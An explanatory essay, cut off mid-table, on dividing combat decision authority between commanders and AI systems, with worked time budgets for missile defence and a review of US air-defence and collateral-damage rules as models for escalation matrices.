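# Dividing decision authority between commanders and AI in high-speed combat, and writing escalation matrices into doctrine

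## What do "decision authority" and "escalation matrix" mean in combat?

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a given combat decision, such as ordering an attack. Armed forces assign it in advance to particular posts. A ship's captain may hold it for some targets, a general at a headquarters for others, and a government minister for a few. When the decision is whether to fire on a particular target or class of targets, the right is called engagement authority. Holders of either can delegate it within limits, and for most of military history they delegated it to other people.

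Software now sifts sensor data and proposes targets. Some weapons can select a target and fire on it without further human input, sometimes faster than a person can make sense of the screen. Commanders therefore have to work out which decisions to leave to a machine, which a person must make, and which should go to someone more senior. An escalation matrix is one way to record this. For each kind of situation, the table lists who or what decides, the time limit, the higher authority to consult, and the default action if nobody answers.

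*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that armed forces change their processes, culture and delegation of authority, not just their technology.

### Authority moves, responsibility stays

*Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's basic doctrine on command, defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act or command". An Australian statute of 1903 gives command of the whole force to the Chief of the Defence Force, who assigns parts of it to other commanders. These commanders in turn let subordinates and staff make decisions in their name in specified areas.

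A commander who delegates authority for a task remains responsible for how it turns out, "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The doctrine's example is General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command. In 2017 he told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility for a raid in Yemen in which forces under his command lost a serviceman and an aircraft and caused between four and twelve civilian casualties.

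Unlike a machine, a lieutenant who receives authority also becomes answerable for using it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that responsibility for legal determinations rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. A glossary by US security experts (Brookings, 2024) defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do, and control as the act of telling them. People or systems that carry out control often act on a commander's behalf without holding the commander's authority. On that reading, a missile battery in automatic mode has no engagement authority of its own. It carries out a decision that an officer made earlier, in general terms, by switching the mode on. Saying that a machine "takes" a decision is shorthand for this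 arrangement.

### The six steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack on a newly found target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Soldiers often call the sequence the kill chain.

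Most air attacks are scheduled in advance. Planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing the air tasking order, which normally schedules one day of missions. Dynamic targeting is for targets found too late to be included, and crews may have to complete it in minutes. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the steps as follows.

In the find step, sensors detect something that might be a target. In the fix step, staff confirm what it is, locate it precisely enough to attack, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable, which introduces the first deadline in the process. Tracking means watching the target continuously. If the sensors lose it, staff may have to return to the fix step or even the find step.

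The step called "target" requires most of the judgment. Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it. They check the plan against the law of war, the no-strike list, and the rules of engagement, which are the orders stating when, where and against whom force is allowed. They also estimate the harm to civilians, then seek approval to attack. This can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. Assessment then establishes what the attack did and whether to repeat it.

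There are therefore two human decisions, the approval in the target step and the order in the engage step, and different people may make them. For missions on the daily schedule, the aircrew normally hold engagement authority once the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, has approved the plan. For dynamic targets, the US Air Force wants the authority to be held by whichever command post has the best picture of the situation and direct contact with the weapon's operators.

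AI can advise at every step. It can flag objects in video, match a vehicle to a known type, predict where a lost target will reappear, suggest a weapon, map nearby civilian infrastructure, and compare images from before and after a strike. Ukraine uses it to process more than 50,000 raw video feeds from the front each month, according to Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*. A machine can take the most consequential action, applying force, only in the engage step. But its advice also influences human decisions because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a system that ranks targets affects which ones its user sees at all.

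According to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. Controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had bombed the site. About four-fifths of the hour passed before the bomber turned towards the target, and decision-support software is meant to shorten that delay. Despite its speed, the strike did not kill Saddam, and US forces captured him that December.

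### Weapons that fire and software that recommends

A person is *in the loop* if the system needs that person's approval for each engagement, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless that person stops it. If the person doesn't respond because they are busy, unsure or cut off, the weapon does not fire in the first case but does in the second.

The Cove's *The 90-Second War*, an article on the Australian Army's professional forum, presents the move from the first arrangement to the second as already under way. It argues that once the cycle from sensor to decision drops below 90 seconds, a person in the loop becomes a bottleneck, and the commander can supervise and intervene but can no longer meaningfully originate every decision. Analysts projected the 90-second figure for particular instances, so it does not show that combat in general now runs at that speed.

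The US Defense Department, as quoted by Brookings, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends what to do, and leaves the decision to a person.

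Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems are also used beforehand to select targets and afterward to assess damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The user of an autonomous weapon must judge before activating it whether its attacks will be lawful, and that judgment may no longer hold once civilians move. The user of a decision-support system can judge each strike on its own facts, but may rely too heavily on the system, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

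The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. In manual mode, the operator of a US Patriot air-defence battery decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the same battery engages the target independently. Only the setting and the orders that govern it have changed. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that decision support can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve whatever it proposes. They therefore recommend looking at "control architectures", meaning who may authorise a system's use, under what conditions and with how much automation. An escalation matrix would be one part of such an architecture.

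US policy on AI in combat has so far applied mainly to weapons. Members of the House of Representatives have proposed extending Pentagon guidelines to AI that supports or recommends the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, called this a "big change".

### Mission command

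Most Western armed forces aspire to a leadership style called mission command, in which the commander states the aim and subordinates choose the means. Prussian generals developed it in the nineteenth century, largely because armies had begun to move too fast and over too great a distance for one headquarters to direct. The Australian Defence Force gives much the same reason today, that the person best placed to make a timely decision is usually the one doing the job. Prescriptive command, at the other end of the spectrum, demands strict compliance with detailed orders and leaves little room for initiative.

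In practice, commanders mix the two. Before the 1918 attack on Hamel, in northern France, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead. His subordinates preferred infantry behind a moving artillery barrage, and Monash gave way. Once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone keep to that plan, and his troops took the position in 93 minutes.

Sources disagree about how much a subordinate should be free to decide. NATO's definition combines centralised intent with "decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that this means little if only execution is delegated, since even Russia's rigid system leaves execution to the lower ranks. On the stricter view, only the intent should come from the top, and subordinates should decide as well as act.

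The dispute affects whether a weapon can count as a subordinate. A weapon with a list of permitted targets could count as one if mission command means only delegated execution, but not if it means judging how best to serve the commander's purpose when the plan has broken down. In the second case, commanders have to give the weapon explicit rules for whatever they leave to it, which puts an escalation matrix near the prescriptive end of the spectrum. The Australian Defence Force says prescriptive command slows reactions when events outrun the instructions and erodes trust if commanders use it without need. Its doctrine still accepts tight control in some settings, including periods of strategic competition in which "miscalculation could be calamitous".

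### Two meanings of "escalation"

In an office, escalating a problem means passing it to a manager, but in strategy, escalation means widening or intensifying a conflict. An escalation matrix takes its name from the office meaning, for which "referral upward" is a clearer term. The strategic meaning can be called "conflict escalation."

Commanders routinely refer decisions upward. The Australian Defence Force tells its commanders to ask who owns a risk and, if it is not theirs, to pass the decision down or up to the commander who should own it. Brookings defines conflict escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold one or more participants consider significant. A state can escalate unintentionally if it does not mean to cross the threshold or does not foresee that its action will.

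The two are linked, since some decisions go up the chain of command because of what they could set off. A battery commander may be well able to judge whether an aircraft is hostile, but is poorly placed to judge whether shooting it down over a neighbouring country would bring that country into the war. The US Air Force accordingly notes that authority to engage certain sensitive targets may lie above even the joint force commander.

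Referral takes time, however, and depends on a working radio link. Two Australian proposals from 2026 would deliberately slow decisions to provide that time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, from the Asia-Pacific security network APLN, calls for a "slow mode" in decision-support software that would require stronger evidence during a crisis and make uncertainties visible. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* proposes thresholds that slow AI-assisted decisions at key escalation points. Both proposals suit decisions about whether to strike first or strike something new, but they would not help a crew with only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

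### The parts of a matrix

The row below is invented, to show how the parts fit together.

| Situation | Decider | Time limit | Higher authority | Default on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified drone circling near a neutral country's border; no attack under way | Regional air-defence commander | 3 minutes | Joint force commander | Hold fire, keep tracking |

Software might classify the drone and start the clock. The regional commander then decides or refers the matter to the joint force commander, and the three minutes include any time the joint force commander takes. If neither officer answers in time, the battery holds its fire. For a missile already diving on a ship, the same table might set a limit of a few seconds and make firing the default. Without a default in the last column, the crew would have to decide for itself what to do when time ran out.

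"Escalation matrix" is not a settled term in military doctrine. It is more common in customer service and computer support, where it lists whom to call when the first person can't fix a problem. Armed forces already use tables that serve some of the same purposes, and a student guide from the US military's Joint Targeting School (2017) describes several. Its decision matrix for time-sensitive targets lists the priority, target type, desired effect, approval authority and acceptable level of risk, so that subordinates can act without consulting the joint force commander about every target. Its delivery standards matrix covers high-payoff targets, meaning those whose loss by the enemy would significantly help the commander's plan succeed. The matrix sets criteria for each one, such as its size, its activity and the accuracy of its reported location, and units "automatically" engage any target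 that meets them. In context, "automatically" means without a further request for approval, so the table is an early form of deciding in advance.

The Joint Targeting School lists no column in these tables that sets a time limit for the approving officer or a default if the officer does not answer. A third table, the attack guidance matrix, has a "when" column, but it refers to the timing of the attack. Newer tables may differ, but outsiders cannot check the current US manual on dynamic targeting, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), because its distribution is restricted.

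The closest public proposal is in another article on The Cove, from 2026. It proposes that the Australian defence department publish a matrix that crosses five phases of targeting with three tempos and three roles for AI, from decision support to a recommendation that the machine also executes. The article deliberately leaves all 45 cells empty. It also suggests that units require a second officer to agree to AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm. Each unit would write down the threshold, the second officer's rank and role, and the longest delay allowed. The proposal does not include a default if the second officer does not answer in that time.

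## How much time is there to decide?

The time limits in an escalation matrix have to fit the time there is to decide. Planners can estimate this with a time budget. They start with the time available, then subtract the time taken by detection, tracking, communication and the weapon's flight. The time left for judgment can range from nothing to several days.

### A missile at the horizon

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. The radar can first see one of these sea-skimming missiles at a distance of about

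d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. Each height has its own distance to the horizon, and the formula adds the two. (A straight line of sight would give a constant of 3.57, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so they reach further.)

A radar at a height of 20 metres can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from no more than 27.6 km away. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

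The captain has only part of that time to decide. Suppose the ship must stop the missile at least 3 km away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The radar needs 8 seconds to establish a reliable track, and sending the order and launching take another 4. These figures are invented to illustrate the subtraction.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92.1 s | 30.7 s |
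| Last 3 km, too close to intercept | −10.0 s | −3.3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −3.0 s | −3.0 s |
| Detection and tracking | −8.0 s | −8.0 s |
| Sending the order and launching | −4.0 s | −4.0 s |
| **Left for judgment** | **67.1 s** | **12.4 s** |

The faster missile has three times the speed but leaves less than a fifth as much time for judgment, because the ship's own delays stay the same. This time budget allows for only one shot. If the captain wants time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses, and needs three seconds to see the miss and fire again, the first interceptor has to meet the fast missile 8.4 km out, which leaves about one second for judgment.

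Hesitation also lets the missile get closer. In a textbook example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a missile flying at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer during the ten seconds a defender takes to react. The 900-metre-per-second missile would come 9 km closer in that time, about a third of the distance from the horizon to the defender.

US crews in the Red Sea have had similarly little time. In 2024 Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS that he could see incoming Houthi missiles one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide how to respond, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. He therefore had at most a quarter of the warning time to decide. These were ballistic missiles, which arrive from high altitude, so the formula above doesn't apply to them. CBS News' *U.S. Navy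 three-star admiral discusses the mission* notes that crews may also have to choose a weapon in those seconds.

Better sensors can provide more time to decide. An aircraft's radar at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same sea-skimming missile from 235 km away, giving more than four minutes' warning if the missile travels at 900 metres per second. The aircraft would have to distinguish the missile from reflections off the water and send its track to the ship. A navy that can do this may not need to delegate the decision to a machine.

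### From milliseconds to days

Active protection systems, which armoured vehicles carry to shoot down incoming rockets and missiles just before impact, have the least time to decide. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second. Detecting and hitting it take up most of that time, so the system has milliseconds to decide whether to fire. The crew decides earlier, when choosing whether to switch the system on with their own infantry or civilians nearby.

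In point defence, a ship or base has seconds to protect itself against a weapon coming straight at it. Engineers were automating this kind of defence long before the current wave of AI. Prengaman (2001) describes a US Navy demonstration programme, begun in 1991, for an "automated, quick-response" defence against several air targets at once. Ousborne (1993) called more automation essential for shortening a ship's reaction time, and also called for better controls so that people could direct and monitor the system, because the rules of engagement and target identification were complex.

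Dynamic targeting usually allows minutes, and sometimes an hour, as in the 2003 attempt to bomb Saddam Hussein. Planned air strikes allow days, and the 72-hour US timeline for them dates from the Vietnam War. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides that timeline into four stages. Setting objectives takes 12 hours, developing the target list takes 24, matching weapons and aircraft to targets takes 30 and partly overlaps with the previous stage, and writing the orders takes 6. Much of this time is spent on coordination, because every strike aircraft needs a crew, a suitable weapon, radio frequencies and often a refuelling tanker, and a change to one mission can disrupt many others.

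Ground units plan on a shorter timescale. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes prototype software from the US military academy at West Point that simulates plans for small infantry units. Corbett assumes that its results must arrive within six hours to be useful.

### Who sets the clock

In the missile example, the enemy sets the deadline, and a captain who misses it may lose the ship. A fleeting target, such as an enemy commander changing cars, also has a deadline, but missing it usually means a lost opportunity. A mobile missile launcher is a harder case, since one that gets away may fire later. A bridge or a barracks will normally still be there tomorrow. If staff have only minutes to review a strike on one, it is probably because their own headquarters wants more strikes that day.

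The 2026 US campaign against Iran shows how this second kind of pressure builds up. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), an average of one target every 86 seconds.

Reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds to judge each target, because staff can prepare targets long in advance and work in parallel. On average, the number of reviews under way equals the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each review takes (Little's law). If a target arrives every 86.4 seconds and each review takes ten minutes, about seven reviews must run at once (600 ÷ 86.4 ≈ 7).

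Seven reviewers at a time, or 14 people on 12-hour shifts, is a modest demand for a large headquarters. But if the reviews were more thorough, with two people spending half an hour on each, about 42 reviewers would be needed at a time. Targets also tend to arrive in bunches, so a staff that can handle the daily average may still fall behind in the busiest hours.

Suppose the headquarters has only five reviewers on duty. They can complete 720 ten-minute reviews in a day. The commander can limit strikes to 720 targets, find two more reviewers, or cut each review to just over seven minutes. The shorter reviews would be due to the shortage of reviewers rather than to enemy action, though they may look like a response to the speed of modern war.

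US Army leaders have a far more demanding goal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that they want firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, ten-minute reviews would keep 167 people busy at once. A team of 20 would have 72 seconds of working time for each decision if they did nothing else. Some dismissals may need only a glance, but a decision to strike often needs more.

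### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. The cell worked with Maven Smart System, decision-support software that gathers sensor data on one map, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco reports that the cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff.

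That comparison is about staff numbers, so it does not show that decisions became a hundred times faster. The evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and from observing one development exercise. Exercises leave out much of what slows people down in war. The two numbers may also not be comparable, since the 20 worked in the cell, while the 2,000 are staff from whom the earlier cell "benefitted". Later accounts state the result more firmly. For example, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel".

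Much of the saving probably comes from automating clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the remark, which sounds more like an impression than a measurement. If the figures were exact, software that did all the collecting would let the same people analyse 33 times as many targets, or spend 33 times as long on each.

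### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has tried to measure what AI adds in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH. Companies had a week or two to build software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Most of the published results come from the Air Force's own public affairs office.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a simulated scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. They had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that their average decision time fell sevenfold and that the machines made about as many errors as the humans. The software run came second, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

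The second experiment involved matching weapons to targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, a roughly 400-fold difference in plans per minute. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer in a hurry could easily miss them. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and puts the software's accuracy on a par with human performance. It says one tool scored 70% for validity and would have passed 90% with a single adjustment, though the higher score is a projection.

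Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Someone who spent five seconds on each solution would need over eight hours to read one company's output. In practice, software would have to choose which solutions to show.

In the third experiment, software took less than a minute to plan operations that combined air, sea, space and cyber forces, while people took about 19 minutes. Assessors rated 97% of the best tool's plans as "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The published results define quality only by that phrase, and do not give the scoring rules, the number of plans, or whether the assessors knew which plans came from machines. They also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance.

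Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the conditions were hard on the humans. The organisers deliberately put them under stress, gave them problems outside their normal training and had them absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

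A decision can take longer than the seconds software needs to write a plan. The Air Force's model has 13 steps between a problem and an executable plan, and the software in this experiment did one of them. If all 13 took equally long, eliminating that one would shorten the process by less than 8%.

### What to do with the time saved

Speed is valuable when the enemy sets the deadline. If software cut detection and tracking in the missile example from eight seconds to four, the captain facing the faster missile would have 16.4 seconds for judgment, about a third more. Faster staff work can also prevent mistakes in planned strikes. Different headquarters often keep separate copies of target lists, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a planner with an old copy could approve a target that someone else has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared list that updates immediately would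 reduce that risk.

But faster targeting alone brings diminishing returns. Artillery that finds targets sooner also runs out of shells sooner, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest using AI to plan ammunition deliveries. They also suggest using it to assign aircraft to missions, which might then take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. Both proposals aim to save time in parts of the process where a delay adds little to anyone's judgment. They doubt that AI can reliably choose the weapon for each target and plan the attack in detail, so they would leave those tasks to experienced people.

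They note that staff could use the hours saved on delivery planning either to react sooner or to review plans and explore alternatives. Institutions may push staff to react sooner. The brief lists "pressure to further reduce the time and people in decision cycles" as a risk. A leader who sees software assemble information in seconds may underestimate how long people need to judge it. The headquarters may then cut so many staff that it cannot manage if the software fails.

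Watson goes further in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, arguing that "speed must be governed". Faster decisions may help a force win an engagement but leave political leaders less time to correct a misreading during a crisis. Watson supports this with an imagined confrontation in the western Pacific, which gives a reason for caution but does not measure the danger.

The Air Force's emphasis has begun to shift beyond speed alone. In a later round of DASH, the organisers changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or errors. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time", and that later experiments will give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

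## What rules for delegating fire decisions do armed forces already use?

Long before today's AI, air-defence crews had only seconds to decide. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces the first autonomous functions in large US weapon systems to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Fear of atomic air attack then sped up their development. From the late 1950s, the SAGE system combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one. The operators gave the order to engage.

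Armed forces already have rules for delegating fire decisions, and several serve some of the functions of an escalation matrix. Many of the US rules appear in the 2017 edition of *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers. The Joint Chiefs reissued it in 2023, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The basic scheme seems to have survived, since the Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes the same authorities and control tools.

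### Hold, tight and free

Weapons control status is an order that sets how certain an air-defence unit must be about a target before it fires. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

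The difference matters most when nobody can identify an aircraft. A battery on weapons tight must hold fire, while a battery on weapons free may shoot the aircraft down. A neutral airliner with a faulty transponder is therefore much safer under weapons tight than under weapons free.

The area air defence commander, who runs air defence for the whole joint force, sets the status and can delegate the power to set it. The status can vary by weapon, area and type of threat. For example, batteries might be on tight for aircraft and on free for ballistic missiles, or the commander might declare a weapons free zone around important government buildings and keep everywhere else on tight. Under either status, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally fire at it, whoever launched it.

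Commanders also issue air-defence warnings, coded white, yellow or red as an attack becomes more likely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that a change of warning should not automatically prescribe a specific action. A red warning doesn't loosen the firing rules unless someone also decides to change the status.

When a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, it begins what the manual calls autonomous operations, meaning that the unit acts alone, not that machines are in control. Its commander takes full responsibility for firing, within the rules of engagement, the existing control status and any earlier orders. The status in force when the link failed therefore remains the default. If headquarters declared weapons free an hour before a ceasefire and a unit lost contact in between, that unit would still be on weapons free.

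### Who identifies and who fires

US air defence separates three kinds of authority. Identification authority is the power to label a track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Commit authority lets a headquarters order a unit to prepare, for instance by sending a fighter towards an intruder or telling a battery to track it. Firing requires engagement authority, and a unit that holds both commit and engagement authority must still treat the decision to engage as separate from the decision to commit.

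This separation lets a junior headquarters act early with less risk of escalation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that the joint force commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority at a higher level "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command". The fighter can be on its way while a higher headquarters decides whether to fire, so referring the decision upward uses time that the unit needs for preparation anyway.

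Which level of command holds engagement authority also depends on the target. In the manual's example, the smallest short-range units hold it for cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries hold it for ballistic missiles. A sector headquarters or above normally holds it for enemy aircraft. In general, the lowest levels hold authority over targets that leave little time to respond and have nobody on board. Authority to fire the long-range interceptors that protect the United States itself originates with the president.

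Headquarters can supervise batteries in two ways. Under centralised control, which is normal against aircraft, a battery must ask permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or stop two batteries firing at the same target. These arrangements resemble having a person in the loop and a person on the loop, respectively, except that headquarters is supervising other people rather than a machine.

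Aircraft carriers, ships with the Aegis combat system and Patriot batteries can already label tracks automatically, with "no man in the loop". The Joint Chiefs say this saves time but can cause friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy. Automatic labelling also weakens the separation between the authority to identify and the authority to engage. On weapons tight, the label "hostile" permits a unit to fire, so software that assigns it has made much of the decision before the officer with engagement authority considers it.

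### Aegis and command by negation

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill" and able to track more than 100 targets.

Its operators control the software partly through doctrine statements. Despite the name, these are instructions to a computer, which set the conditions under which it takes a given action. An invented statement might tell the system to engage any track that meets all of these conditions:

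- it is flying faster than 250 metres per second and lower than 100 metres;
- it is within 25 km, on a course that will pass within 2 km of the ship;
- it has not identified itself as friendly.

An airliner at 10,000 metres fails the height test, so the system ignores it. A drone at 50 metres per second fails the speed test, so the crew would need another statement to cover it or have to decide for themselves. A friendly fighter flying home low and fast with a broken transponder would meet every condition.

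The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, distinguishes automatic and semiautomatic modes of air defence. In automatic mode, a system such as Aegis can fire on tracks that meet the numerical criteria of an active statement. In semiautomatic mode, the system does part of the work and an operator completes the engagement. An officer who activates an automatic statement is therefore deciding in advance about all targets that meet its criteria.

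Navies use a similar arrangement between people, called command by negation. A subordinate announces an intended action and carries it out unless a superior objects. For example, an air-defence officer announces an intention to fire, then fires if the captain says nothing.

Australian sailors call this command by veto. The Australian Army Research Centre defines it as authority delegated within set limits to speed up decisions, and exercised "in the presence of the officer who made the delegation". The superior must be present because silence implies consent only if that officer is listening and has time to object. In the earlier time budget, the faster missile left 12.4 seconds for judgment. If the subordinate needed three seconds to announce the engagement and the captain needed five to understand and object, the subordinate would have about four seconds to think.

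### Grading the harm to civilians

Air-defence rules mostly concern what the target is, but for strikes on ground targets, commanders also need to know who is nearby. US staff grade the danger to those people using the method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). France published its own manual, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014).

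The US method has five levels. An analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk of harm is unacceptably high, and draws a circle of that radius around the target. If the circle contains no civilian building or other object of concern, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses a more detailed calculation and places tighter restrictions on how to deliver the weapon.

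The radius includes an allowance for missing the target:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Delivery error is the radius within which 90% of weapons should land, and target location error is the radius within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time. If these are 6 and 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres.

A strike with a low estimate can still put people at risk. At the first three levels, an unprotected person standing in the open must have less than a 10% chance of being seriously wounded. The fourth level requires the warhead to explode inside the target building or underground, and allows less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings. The fifth level estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

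In the 2015 version, staff compared that last estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was fixed for each operation. If the cut-off was five, an estimate of four would be "5-Low" and an estimate of six would be "5-High". Every 5-High target had to go through a special review of sensitive targets, as did some others, including any target so close to a border that the weapon's effects would cross it.

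Below 5-High, the president or the defence secretary sets the thresholds and decides who may approve which strikes in each operation. If they give no guidance, the regional commander may set thresholds. The method does not assign these levels to fixed ranks, so a strike that a general can approve in one war may need the defence secretary's approval in another.

US doctrine dropped the cut-off value in 2018. In Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called such values critical because they force a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimates are rigorous and that it keeps updating the method. However, commanders may come to treat any number below a cut-off as acceptable, even though the law of war requires them to weigh the harm against the military gain of each attack.

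The grading is still in use. A course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) refers to an instruction of July 2024, and the course qualifies analysts in five days. Faster software would not fix the method's omissions. The 2015 instruction does not account for passing cars, pedestrians, weapon malfunctions or secondary explosions. It also exempts tank guns and many aircraft cannon, and it does not limit self-defence.

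### Reserved decisions and warning steps

Rules of engagement can keep particular decisions at a higher level of command. They may forbid pilots to fire at aircraft they cannot see or across an international boundary. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the joint force commander may receive authority in advance to cross a border once hostilities begin or under specified conditions. They also recommend having international agreements in place before missile defence begins, because there is little time to engage an incoming missile.

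The procedure for reviewing sensitive targets is secret, according to a list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017), so outsiders cannot check whether it gives the approving official a deadline.

Referring too many decisions upward can slow an attack. According to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in the US Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, new communications in the first six months of major combat in Afghanistan cut the link between sensors and weapons from hours to minutes in some cases, but so many requests went to senior leaders for approval that the whole process slowed down. Leaders intervened "simply because they could", and some fast-moving targets got away. In contrast, during Operation Southern Watch, which enforced a no-fly zone over southern Iraq, pilots had many restrictions on attacking Iraqi air defences but very little interference in how they flew their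 missions. Restrictions that crews know beforehand appear to slow them less than the possibility that a senior leader will intervene.

Soldiers dealing with an uncertain threat often follow escalation-of-force steps. "Escalation" here has a third sense, in which one unit gradually increases the force it uses against one possible attacker. At a checkpoint, soldiers might shout a warning, show their weapons, fire a warning shot, fire at the car's engine and finally fire at the driver. The same principle appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules on self-defence, under which forces are to try to de-escalate if there is time and use no more force than a decisive response requires.

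The car's distance limits the time soldiers have for each of the five steps. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in ten seconds, which leaves two seconds per step. If the driver doesn't respond because they haven't heard or understood the warning, the soldiers still move to the next step.

### The five sets of rules compared

Most of the defaults below follow from how the rules work and are not written down as defaults.

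| Rule | Trigger | Decider | Time limit | Default when nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Aircraft or missile in the unit's area | Firing unit, within the status set by the area air defence commander | None stated | Last status stays in force |
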